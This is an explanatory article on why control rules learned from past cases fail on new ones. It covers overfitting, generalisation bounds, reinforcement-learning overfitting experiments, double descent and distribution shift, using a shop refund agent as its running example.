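# Why control rules learned from past cases fail on similar new ones, and how regularisation, validation and monitoring help

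## What a learned control rule is and what it means for one to generalise

A control rule is a mapping from situations to actions. An adaptive AI system learns such rules from past cases, each consisting of a situation, the action taken and its outcome, and keeps changing them as new cases come in. Heating controllers, warehouse robots, game-playing programs and customer-service agents all run on control rules, although they store them in very different forms. As statisticians have long known, a rule can give the right action on every case it was learned from and the wrong action on the next, even when the next case looks much the same. Designers have three main defences against this. Regularisation restrains how closely a rule follows its past cases, validation tests the rule on other cases before anyone relies on it, and monitoring tracks its results in use.

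Every control rule has an action and an applicability condition, which specifies when to take the action. In "if the parcel is late, refund", lateness is the condition and the refund is the action. A rule with a sensible action will still fail if its condition is too broad, and this fault is harder to spot than a bad action because the action worked in every recorded case.

### The origin of the term in planning

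The term "control rule" has a history in AI planning, the study of programs that search for a sequence of steps from a starting state to a goal. *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* (Minton and Carbonell, 1987) describes how a planner called PRODIGY learned search control rules from its solutions, its failures and the interactions between its goals. These rules guided which branch of the search the planner explored and did not act on the outside world.

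Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995), in *Integrating Planning and Learning*, define a control rule as an if-then rule and give an example from a machine shop. The rule applies when the current goal is a spot on a metal part, the planner has chosen the spot-drilling operation, and a spot drill is already in the holder. The planner must then use that drill and consider no other. They call this a select rule. A reject rule removes one option, while a prefer rule only sets the order in which the planner tries the options. A bad prefer rule therefore wastes time, but Veloso and colleagues warn that a bad select or reject rule can remove the solution from the search.

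Users could write these rules by hand, or PRODIGY could learn them. One of its main learning methods took a decision from a past search, proved from a theory of the domain why the decision had succeeded or failed, and kept the conditions that the proof relied on. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, an assessment of Minton's book on the system, pointed to the price: the method needs a complete and correct theory of the domain, and it cannot absorb anything that the theory does not already imply. (Even a correct rule had to earn its place, since, as Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, put it, its benefits must outweigh the cost of testing whether it applies.)

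Most learned control rules today need no theory of the domain, so they can capture regularities that nobody wrote down. But the system infers the rules' conditions from past cases without proving them correct, so whether they hold in other cases has to be tested.

### Three forms of rule

In the simplest learned control rules, only the controller's gains are learned. A basic heating controller sets the heater's power to K × (target temperature − measured temperature), where K is the gain. An adaptive version adjusts K using the room's recorded response. The rule applies in the circumstances in which K was tuned, but the formula doesn't include them. For example, a gain that suits a room with its windows shut will leave the same room too cold with the windows open.

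A second form is a neural policy, a network that takes in a situation and gives a probability for each possible action, usually written π(a|s) for action a in state s. The same weights encode both the condition and the action, and nobody can simply read the condition from them.

Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain such a policy. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to increase its expected total reward. It learns from the results of the actions it tried, without being given the correct ones.

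In imitation learning, the system receives a record of what an expert did in each situation and adjusts its weights to reproduce those choices. It needs no reward signal, but the record contains no evidence about situations the expert never met.

The third form is a written lesson in agent memory. An agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses steps and calls software tools. It stores text after a task, then looks up stored entries before a later task and adds them to the model's instructions, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, calls this explicit experience, which people can read and edit, and contrasts it with implicit experience, which training has built into a model's weights.

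*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses the full loop. The agent retrieves the stored items most similar to the new task, then attempts the task. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the system extracts new items from both successes and failures and adds them to the store. The judge has no access to the true outcome, so the system can store a lesson based on a wrong verdict.

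*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a lesson with a shopping agent. The agent tries to check out without a payment method, gets an error, adds the payment details and succeeds. The useful lesson is to call the function that lists payment methods before checkout and confirm that the list is not empty. "Make sure payment works" would be too vague to act on. Fang and colleagues also want each lesson to keep a link to the episode behind it, so that somebody can later check whether the lesson was sound.

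Designs differ in whether they store the applicability condition separately. An item in *ReasoningBank* has a title, a one-sentence description and a content field, and the agent retrieves it by similarity. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) observes that standard retrieval scores measure relevance, not applicability. *Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stores an activation condition, a procedure and a termination condition for each skill. One example skill activates when a task begins and no feedback is available yet. The agent then lists the hypotheses that fit the task's constraints and takes the exploratory action that most reduces uncertainty. The skill ends once feedback arrives.

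Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a general definition of a skill as a tuple (C, π, T, R), in which C is the applicability condition, π the policy, T the test for stopping and R the interface through which other programs call the skill. C is a function that takes the agent's observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill is appropriate and 0 if it is not. It corresponds to what reinforcement learning researchers call an initiation set, the set of states in which a multi-step action may begin. Jiang and colleagues note that in practice many systems compute a score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold, so the boundary of the condition depends on the chosen threshold.

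### A refund rule

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that has learned the rule "if the parcel is late, refund" from 200 past cases. In all 200, the shop had shipped the goods itself, so it could decide on the refund. The shop then opens its site to outside sellers, and the same agent receives complaints about their orders. The seller must decide on refunds for these orders, so the agent should pass the complaint on to the seller. But the customer's message may be word for word the same as one of the 200, and the agent follows its rule and gives a refund.

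The record was accurate, and every refund in it was correct. The agent drew a rule that fits the whole record, but a narrower rule, "if the parcel is late and the shop shipped it, refund", fits it too.

### True error and error on past cases

To state what went wrong, it helps to separate two quantities that are easy to run together. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, set them out for the simple setting in which each situation has one right answer. Let h be the rule, x a situation and f(x) the right action for it. Let D be the distribution of situations, that is, the source that produces cases and makes some more likely than others. The true error is the probability that the rule gets a newly drawn case wrong:

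E(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D

The learner cannot calculate this, because it knows neither D nor f. It can calculate the error on its m past cases, where yᵢ is the recorded right action for case i:

Ê(h) = (number of past cases with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / m

For the refund rule, Ê is 0/200. The generalisation gap is E(h) − Ê(h), where the new cases come from the same source as the past ones.

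A rule's error on new cases can be much larger than its error on past ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine a newcomer to an island who must learn to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty, when half of the island's papayas are. One possible rule gives the recorded answer for any papaya identical to one already tasted and "not tasty" for all others. This rule makes no errors on past cases but is wrong about half of new papayas, no better than a coin toss. A learner that considers only past cases has no basis for rejecting this rule and may even favour it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same point with two students. On old exam questions, the student who has memorised every answer outscores the one who has worked out patterns that are right 90% of the time.

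A small gap does not by itself show that a rule generalises well. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define the gap as average return in the training environments minus average return in the test environments. The order is reversed from the one used for error because higher reward is better. They note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly in both, and they recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, not instead of it. A rule generalises well when its true error is low, while the gap measures how much its performance on past cases overstates its performance on new ones.

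### Training, validation and test cases

The error on past cases, Ê, tends to be lower than the error on new cases, E, because a learner picks its rule for doing well on those past cases, and some of that success is luck that will not repeat. For a rule fixed in advance, Ê averaged over random samples equals E exactly. Measuring the learned rule on held-out cases, which played no part in learning, avoids this bias.

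Practitioners usually hold out two such sets from the training cases used to learn the rule. They use the validation set to compare candidate rules or settings, for example a larger network against a smaller one, and the test set to estimate the error of the rule they finally choose. The test set has to be separate because the candidate that does best on the validation cases may owe part of its score to luck, and *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) notes that the validation loss tends to be lower than the true loss. In machine-learning competitions, a judge withholds the test set from the contestants. Minton's experiments with PRODIGY already followed much the same procedure. Zito-Wolf describes a learning phase that generated rules, a settling phase that measured which ones saved effort, and a testing phase on problems of increasing difficulty.

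If a rule has a true error rate of ε, the chance that it gets m independent held-out cases all right is (1 − ε)^m. A rule with a 2% error rate would get 200 such cases all right about 1.8% of the time, so a run without errors is good evidence that the true rate is below 2%. A rule with a 1% error rate would do so about 13% of the time, so the same run is much weaker evidence that the rate is below 1%. The refund agent's original 200 cases can't be used for this calculation because the rule was learned from them, but another 200 could be.

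The fresh cases must also come from the same source as the cases the rule will handle in use. The calculation assumes that cases are independent and all come from the same D, which statisticians call the independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) assumption. Suppose late parcels from outside sellers grow to a tenth of the agent's work. The rule is wrong on every one of them, so its error in use is at least 10%. Yet it could make no mistakes on 200 fresh complaints about goods the shop had shipped, and the generalisation gap could be zero.

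Kirk and colleagues make the same distinction among reinforcement learning tests. Many older benchmarks, such as Atari games, evaluated a policy in the same environment it was trained in, which makes the gap zero by construction. Procgen, a suite of games that generates each level from a numerical seed, normally trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. Those 200 are drawn at random from that range, so the training and test levels come from the same source. When a robot policy is trained in simulation and used in the real world, the new cases come from a different source, and a good score on unseen simulated cases is not enough to tell how well the policy will do there.

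Written lessons can also generalise to new tasks. Fang and colleagues report that letting their agent read lessons from earlier runs raised scenario completion by up to 14.3 percentage points on held-out tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

A single success rate does not show why a rule fails. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) makes this criticism of how written skills are evaluated, and it also applies to rules stored as controller gains or network weights. An evaluation needs to distinguish five causes of failure, each of which leaves different evidence.

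- Overfitting: learning has fitted accidental features of the past cases, and the error is low on those cases but clearly higher on held-out cases from the same source.
- Distribution shift: the process that produces the new cases differs from the one that produced the old, and the error stays low on fresh cases from the old source while it rises on the new ones.
- Underspecification: several rules score equally on the available cases but act differently on others, and repeated training runs with the same held-out score disagree with one another on the new cases.
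- Feedback: the rule's own actions change the cases that reach it later, and the mix of cases moves where the rule is in use but not where an older rule still runs.
- Lost conditions: a stored lesson leaves out a condition that held in the episode behind it, and the agent fails with the lesson, succeeds without it, and succeeds again once somebody writes the condition back in.

A single failure can have more than one cause. The orders from outside sellers are a shift in the refund agent's cases, and the shift does harm because the wide and narrow rules fit the 200 old cases equally well.

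## Overfitting to accidents of the past cases

Any collection of past cases contains accidents, patterns that hold in those cases but not in the source that produced them. In a shop's records, for example, most late parcels may happen to have odd order numbers. A learner overfits when it builds such a pattern into its rule. This can happen even with accurate records and a bug-free program, if the learner compares many candidate rules on the same few cases and keeps the one that scores best.

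### Choosing the best of many rules

Suppose the shop wants a rule to decide which complaints a manager should see, and half of all complaints need a manager. A program generates 1,000 candidate rules from irrelevant details such as the last digit of the order number, the customer's initials and the minute the message arrived. Each rule is right half the time, independently of the others. The program scores all 1,000 rules on 20 past complaints.

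The chance that a given rule gets at least 16 of the 20 right is the chance that a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 20 tosses. Adding up the ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right gives

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0059

so about 6 of the 1,000 rules will manage it. The chance that at least one does is about 99.7%. The program will therefore almost certainly pick a rule with an error of 20% or less on the past complaints, and that rule's true error is 50%.

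A score of 16 out of 20 would be good evidence for a single rule proposed before anyone saw the complaints, since luck alone produces a score that high about 6 times in 1,000. The same score is almost no evidence for a rule chosen as the best of 1,000. *Overfitting Explained* (1997) traces overfitting to confusing these two situations. Most modelling algorithms repeatedly find the best of several components and then test whether it is good enough to add to the model. The test treats the best component's score as if no other components had been tried. But the highest of several scores tends to be higher by chance than a single score would be, so components with no real value pass the test.

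Training a neural network changes its weights in small steps, mostly towards fewer errors on the past cases. Training doesn't go through a list of rules, but it still searches a great many of them, guided by the past cases, so luck affects the choice of rule here too.

With more cases, a worthless rule is much less likely to score well by luck. On 200 complaints, it would need 160 right answers to reach the same 80%, and the chance that any of the 1,000 rules does so is below one in a trillion.

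### A bound for a finite set of rules

In their lecture notes *A framework for supervised learning*, Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) use two steps to derive a bound on how large the gap can plausibly get. Let n be the number of past cases and H the number of rules in the set.

They begin with one rule h that somebody fixed before seeing the cases. Its error on past cases, Ê(h), is an average of n scores, 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and has the true error, E(h), as its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent, bounded numbers strays far from its expected value. Here it gives, for any distance ε,

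P(|Ê(h) − E(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

This doesn't yet cover a rule that the learner picked because it did well on those same cases. To cover it, Bloch and colleagues use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With H rules, that gives

P(at least one rule has |Ê(h) − E(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2H exp(−2nε²)

Now set the right-hand side equal to d, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule in the set satisfies

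|Ê(h) − E(h)| ≤ √((ln H + ln(2/d)) / 2n)

Because the statement holds for all the rules at once, it holds for the chosen one, however the learner chose it.

With 1,000 rules, 200 cases and d = 0.05, the bound is 0.16. A rule with no errors on the past cases would then have a true error of at most 16%, with a 5% risk that the bound fails. With 2,000 cases, the bound falls to 0.05. The number of rules matters much less because the bound depends on its logarithm. With a million rules and 200 cases, the bound is 0.21. For the 20 complaints, the bound is 0.51, which is larger than the 30-point gap in the example, so it is no useful assurance to the shop.

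Bloch and colleagues also show that, when the bound holds, the chosen rule's true error exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most twice the bound. Enlarging the set may add a better rule, but it also makes that rule harder to find by counting errors.

The derivation assumes that the cases are i.i.d., meaning that they are independent and come from the same source. If one snowstorm delayed 150 of the 200 parcels, the record holds much less evidence than 200 separate delays would. The set of rules must also be fixed before the designer sees the cases. If a designer reads the cases and then writes a rule to suit them, H must include every rule the designer might have written had the cases been different, and nobody knows how many there are.

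For large networks the bound is correct but almost useless. Course notes from the University of Washington point out that ln H cannot serve as a measure when the set of rules is infinite. On a computer the set is finite, but still very large. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2 to the power of 32 million settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With 10,000 cases the formula gives a bound of 33, although the gap between two error rates can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion independent cases, yet networks of this size often do well on new cases after training on far fewer.

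### Agents that memorised their mazes

Testing an agent in its training environment, still common practice in reinforcement learning in 2018, cannot distinguish memorising from learning. To tell them apart, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes and tested them on mazes kept out of training. The agents had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones. The maximum reward in every maze was 2.1.

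An agent sees many situations in each maze, so one could have expected little overfitting. To test how much the networks could memorise, Zhang and colleagues ran a second version in which they flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with probability one half. The flips stayed the same whenever the agent returned to a maze, so it could memorise them, but they followed no pattern that could help in a new maze. The test mazes kept their original signs.

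The table gives the rewards that Zhang and colleagues report for convolutional networks on the simplest kind of maze.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Random signs: training | Random signs: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every group of agents had a perfect training score, so that score could not be used to predict which groups would fail on new mazes. With random reward signs, the agents learned 1,000 mazes almost perfectly but learned nothing that helped them on other mazes. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar result for a simulated throwing task with continuous actions, in which agents fitted randomised rewards perfectly in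 training and failed on the test set.

The row for 1,000 mazes also shows why counting rules is not enough. Networks of the same kind, trained in the same way on the same number of mazes, had a gap of 0.1 with normal rewards and 2.1 with random signs. A bound that depends only on the number of rules and the number of cases is the same for both, so it must be loose enough to allow for the memorisers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a tighter bound would have to measure the complexity of the trained network instead of the whole set of rules it could have learned. They wrote that how to do this was largely an open problem.

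Besides the number of mazes, the one factor found to matter was the learner's inductive bias, meaning its preferences among rules before it has seen any case. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, which suits a maze where an object is worth the same wherever it lies. A plain fully connected network has no such built-in preference. After training on 100 normal mazes, it scored 0.9 on the test, while an enlarged convolutional network scored 1.4, even though the convolutional network was at least as good at memorising random mazes.

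Common precautions of the time did not reveal which agents had memorised their training mazes. One made the environment repeat the agent's previous action with some probability, so that a fixed sequence of moves would fail. Another started the agent from random positions. Zhang and colleagues applied both to overfitted agents in their training mazes, but the scores stayed high, and only tests in new mazes revealed the problem. The agents had learned what to do from many positions in each training maze, so they could recover from small disturbances.

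### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with more variety, using Procgen, their suite of 16 generated games described earlier. For each game they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million time steps, and tested them on held-out levels. In almost every game the agents overfitted strongly to the small sets, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

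In many games, the training score also rose as the number of training levels grew past a certain point. The opposite usually happens in supervised learning, where a larger training set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large set prepare the agent for the harder ones.

Cobbe and colleagues also imitated the older way of training, in which an agent meets the same levels in the same order every time and returns to the start when it fails. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Over millions of time steps they had experienced perhaps twenty different levels, so n in the bound is closer to twenty than to millions.

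Ten thousand training levels are not always enough to close the gap between training and test performance. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a sizeable gap remained after training on 20,000 mazes of varying size, in which the agent could see only the nine-by-nine patch around it.

Later researchers have treated the overfitting as established. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant generalisation gaps in all 16 Procgen games with PPO, the standard algorithm that Cobbe and colleagues had used. For *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), Moulin and Elbers trained 3,000 agents on one Procgen game, CoinRun, giving each agent 20 levels and testing it on 500 new ones. They used the results to build a predictor that estimates, from an agent's weights alone, how well it will generalise, and they added this estimate to the training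 objective. They report better scores on new levels than with ordinary PPO. But overfitting was to be expected with only 20 levels per agent, and their results don't show whether agents trained on thousands of levels still overfit.

The level counts are also a poor guide to many agents in use in 2026. The Procgen agents learned each game from scratch, but an agent built on a large language model has already had a great deal of training. It may need far fewer cases to learn a good rule, or it may bring habits that no game level would have taught it.

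### When a perfect fit does no harm

Textbooks long taught that as the set of rules available to a learner grows richer, the error on new cases should fall and then rise, in a U-shaped curve. A set that is too simple contains no good rule, and one that is too rich leads the learner to fit accidents of the past cases. On this view, a learner that fits every past case exactly has probably fitted accidents too.

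Belkin and colleagues, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), argued that as a model grows, its error on new cases falls, rises to a peak around the point where the model is just large enough to fit every past case, then falls again. They called this shape "double descent".

A small example shows how a larger model can do less damage. Suppose a heating controller has one past case, in which the window was open by 0.1 metres and the right heater power was 1 kilowatt. The rule power = w₁ × opening has one weight, which must be 10 to fit the case. If the window is later open by 0.5 metres, the rule gives 5 kilowatts. Now add a constant, so that power = w₁ × opening + w₂. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the case exactly. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero ends at the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about 0.10 and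 0.99, which gives 1.04 kilowatts at 0.5 metres. If the window has little effect on the power needed, the larger rule is much closer to right, even though both fit the past case exactly.

The extra weight helps only because training favours small weights and small weights work well in this room. The one-weight rule could be better in a room where the window matters a lot. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the second fall in error to well-chosen inductive biases.

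The double descent curve does not appear everywhere. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that researchers had found it in random forests (collections of decision trees) as well as neural networks, but that seeing the peak can require testing many closely spaced model sizes under particular experimental conditions. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) mentions a 2023 paper proposing that double descent may not be inherent to deep learning. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better in Procgen, including one with about 16 times as many weights as the smallest of the same design. This goes against the simple U-shaped account, although they were not looking for a peak and did not report one.

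### Learning from a single example

A language model provides a more extreme case of a perfect fit that did no harm. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. The model attempted the problem repeatedly, receiving a reward of 1 when its final answer matched the recorded one and 0 otherwise. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems that included the single problem.

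In another run, the model trained on a single problem that asked for the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail. Within 100 training steps it was solving the problem almost every time, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, again long after the model had mastered the problem.

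By step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem had become a mixture of correct working and unreadable text in several languages. The model had clearly overfitted this one example in some sense, but its work on other problems was not visibly worse. It still wrote normal solutions to the test problems and scored 74% on MATH500.

The model could keep learning because the training objective included a term that rewarded varied output. The variation occasionally produced wrong answers to the sail problem that training could correct. Without that term, Wang and colleagues saw little improvement after about step 150.

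Wang and colleagues saved the model at many points during training and reported the versions that did best on the tests themselves, so their scores are subject to the same selection effect as the 1,000 rules. This effect might account for part of the smaller rises, such as the one of 3.4 points, though it could not produce a rise of 37 points.

The main objection is that one problem can't have taught the model much mathematics, so the training must have brought out abilities it already had. Wang and colleagues largely agree, and several of their results support this view. Before training, the model put its answer in the required format on 60% of the MATH500 problems. When they rewarded it for giving any answer in a readable format, right or wrong, its accuracy reached 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem instead raised accuracy to 72.8%. Rewarding format alone therefore produced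 about four-fifths of the gain.

A larger model, with 7 billion weights, rose from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training when its instructions included the sail problem and a worked solution. Training on the problem brought it to 79.2%. Wang and colleagues also cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that the original model eventually does better than the trained one if each can try a problem many times and needs only one success. This suggests that such training makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and does less to add new ones.

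Against this, Wang and colleagues point to 7.4 points of improvement that the format reward did not produce, and to scores on some tests that kept rising after the format had stopped improving. They take this as a possible sign of better reasoning. It may be, but the model could already have had that ability before training, and a comparison with the format reward cannot show whether training created it or only brought it out.

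If the objection is right, the experiment is weaker evidence against the selection argument than it first appears. The model had already learned how to solve such problems from an enormous body of text and mathematics, not just from the one case, and the last stage of training mostly had to make it use what it knew. A model with less relevant knowledge should then gain less, and the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, fit this. Its average rose by only 1.5 points after training on the sail problem, and its performance began to decline before step 200 in almost all the set-ups.

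Wang and colleagues also tried giving the sail problem wrong answers. The recorded answer was 12.8, and a more exact one is 12.7; using one or the other made little difference. When they changed the answer to 4, the model learned to give 4, and its best score on MATH500 was 57.0%. When they changed it to an absurd number, which the model never guessed and so was never rewarded for, the model reached 64.4%.

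## Distribution shift between past and new cases

The bound on the generalisation gap holds only if new cases come from the same source as the past ones. In practice they often don't. For example, a courier may change its routes, or the shop may open to outside sellers. The rule itself can also cause the shift, as when customers learn that complaining brings a refund. After a shift, a rule can fail no matter how many cases from the old source it learned from.

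### What can change

Let x be the situation as the agent sees it and y the right action. Two cases with the same x can have different right actions, because the agent may not see everything that matters. The source is therefore a joint distribution over x and y, which factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In covariate shift, the mix of situations changes but the right action in each situation does not:

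P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), while P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x)

For example, the shop starts advertising abroad, and complaints about foreign orders rise from a tenth of all complaints to half. Each foreign complaint needs the same treatment as before.

In label shift, the mix of right actions (or outcomes) changes, but the cases behind each one look the same as before:

P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), while P_new(x|y) = P_old(x|y)

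Suppose a version of the shop refunds lost parcels and asks customers to wait for delayed ones. Its old courier lost 10% of late parcels, and its new one loses 40%. With either courier, the tracking page freezes for 80% of lost parcels and 20% of delayed ones. A frozen page used to mean a 31% chance that the parcel was lost, and now it means 73%, so the best response has changed from asking the customer to wait to giving a refund. The shop can work this out without knowing what happened to any of the new parcels, because the share of late parcels with frozen pages has risen from 26% to 44%, and only a loss rate of 40% would make it 44%.

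In concept shift, the right action for a given situation changes:

P_new(y|x) ≠ P_old(y|x), while P(x) may stay the same

The outside sellers cause this kind of shift for an agent that reads only the customer's message. If the agent also sees who shipped the parcel, the same event is a covariate shift, because the records are new but the right action for each complete record has not changed.

Nobody can detect a pure concept shift from situations alone. A detector that uses only the situation x computes some function of x. Because a pure concept shift leaves the distribution of x unchanged, the distribution of the function's output is unchanged too, and the detector raises an alarm exactly as often as before. Detecting the shift therefore requires finding out the right action for at least some of the new cases, which is a large part of the work of monitoring.

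### Reweighting past cases

For covariate shift there is a direct correction. Suppose 90% of past complaints were domestic and 10% foreign, and the rule errs on 2% of the domestic ones and 30% of the foreign ones. Its error on the past source is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 4.8%

When the new complaints are half domestic and half foreign, the error becomes

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 16%

The rule is no worse at either kind of complaint, but its error has more than tripled.

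Importance weighting estimates the new error from the old cases. Each past case counts in proportion to how much more common its situation has become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

A domestic case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a foreign case gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average of the errors is then 16%. A learner can also minimise the weighted error in training, which gives foreign complaints more influence on the rule it learns. Both uses require only a count of how many new cases are foreign, not the right actions for them.

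The price is a noisier estimate. Of 200 past cases, 20 are foreign, and those 20 now carry half of the total weight. A common formula for the effective number of cases is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 200² / 556 ≈ 72

So the 200 cases carry about as much information as 72 fresh ones. The formula treats all cases as equally noisy, but the foreign ones are noisier here, so the true figure is nearer 50. If only 2 of the 200 had been foreign, each would have had a weight of 50 and the effective number would have been about 8.

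If none of the past cases had been foreign, the weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and there would be no foreign case to weight. Weighting can only increase the influence of situations already in the record. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general argument that two new sources can fit the same past cases and still require different actions, so no learner that sees only the past cases can guarantee a low error on both. For example, one outside seller may want the agent to refund at once and another may want to see every complaint first, while the 200 old cases are the same for both.

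### A bound for a changed source

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality, the basis of the earlier bound, does not hold across two different sources. Ben-David and colleagues proved a replacement in 2010. For every rule h in the set the learner can choose from,

E_new(h) ≤ E_old(h) + ½d + λ

E_old(h) is the rule's true error on the old source, which held-out cases can estimate.

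The distance d between the sources of old and new situations depends on the set of rules. Any two rules in the set disagree on some fraction of old situations and some fraction of new ones, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) also applies this definition to people who change their behaviour in response to a rule. The definition does not involve the right actions, so d can be estimated from samples of old and new situations alone.

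The last term, λ, is the smallest value of E_old + E_new that any single rule in the set achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the best joint rule. Wherever h is wrong on a new case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so

E_new(h) ≤ E_new(h*) + P_new(h ≠ h*)

By the definition of d, the two rules disagree on new cases at most ½d more often than on old ones:

P_new(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_old(h ≠ h*) + ½d

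And wherever they disagree on an old case, at least one of them is wrong:

P_old(h ≠ h*) ≤ E_old(h) + E_old(h*)

Adding these up gives the bound, since E_old(h*) + E_new(h*) = λ.

For the domestic and foreign complaints, E_old is 0.048. Two rules that disagree only on foreign complaints disagree on 10% of old cases and 50% of new ones, so ½d is 0.4. Even if some rule handles both kinds perfectly, so λ is zero, the bound is 0.048 + 0.4 = 0.448, or 44.8%, while the actual error on new cases is 16%. The bound is loose because it must hold for every rule with the same old error, including one whose mistakes are all on foreign complaints.

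A more serious limitation is that λ depends on the right actions in the new cases, which the designer doesn't know. In the earlier example, outside sellers account for a tenth of the new complaints. If the agent sees only the message, old and new cases look alike, so d is zero. The refund rule made no errors on the old source, so E_old is also zero, and λ accounts for the whole 10% error. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), λ is usually intractable to compute, and earlier researchers neglected it because they assumed it was insignificant.

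Efforts to reduce d can raise λ. A common method trains a network to represent situations so that the old and new sources are hard to tell apart. If the agent's records include the seller's name, ½d is 0.1 and λ is zero, because a rule that checks the name can be right everywhere. Removing the name lowers d to zero but raises λ to 0.1, so the sum is unchanged and the agent has lost the one field it needed. In a related result, *Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that when sources differ in what counts as normal, that difference is part of a lower bound on the joint error, and no choice of learning model removes it.

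*From Approximation to Emergence* also describes a more cautious approach. The learner receives past cases with their correct actions and new situations without them, and must either return a rule with low error or reject the new sample. This helps when the new situations look unfamiliar. When the new messages look like the past ones, the learner has no basis for rejecting the sample, and the approach still relies on the assumption that λ is small.

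### A card game with a changed rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game to test how a language model handles distribution shift. They gave the model four playing cards and asked for an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the instructions stated the current rule both times.

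Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is imitation learning applied to a language model, with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In RL, the model produced an equation, a checking program returned a score and comments, and the model could revise the equation. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computing.

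Under the new rule, the starting model solved 11.5% of the problems. RL raised this to 15.0%, whereas further SFT of the same starting model lowered it to 3.4%. The difference was much larger in a navigation task, where training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Accuracy per step started at 80.8% and rose to 91.8% with RL but fell to 1.3% with SFT.

The instructions stated the rule, so the right answer to each complete prompt had not changed. This was therefore a covariate shift for a model that used the instructions, and a concept shift only for a model that used the cards alone.

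The card-game result is modest, since the RL model still failed on 85% of the problems. It also depended on how many times the model could use the checking program. Under the new rule, RL added 5.99 percentage points when the model could check its answer ten times, but only 0.48 when it could check once. The paper's title still became a slogan, and a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), introduces the conclusion with "The answer is clear".

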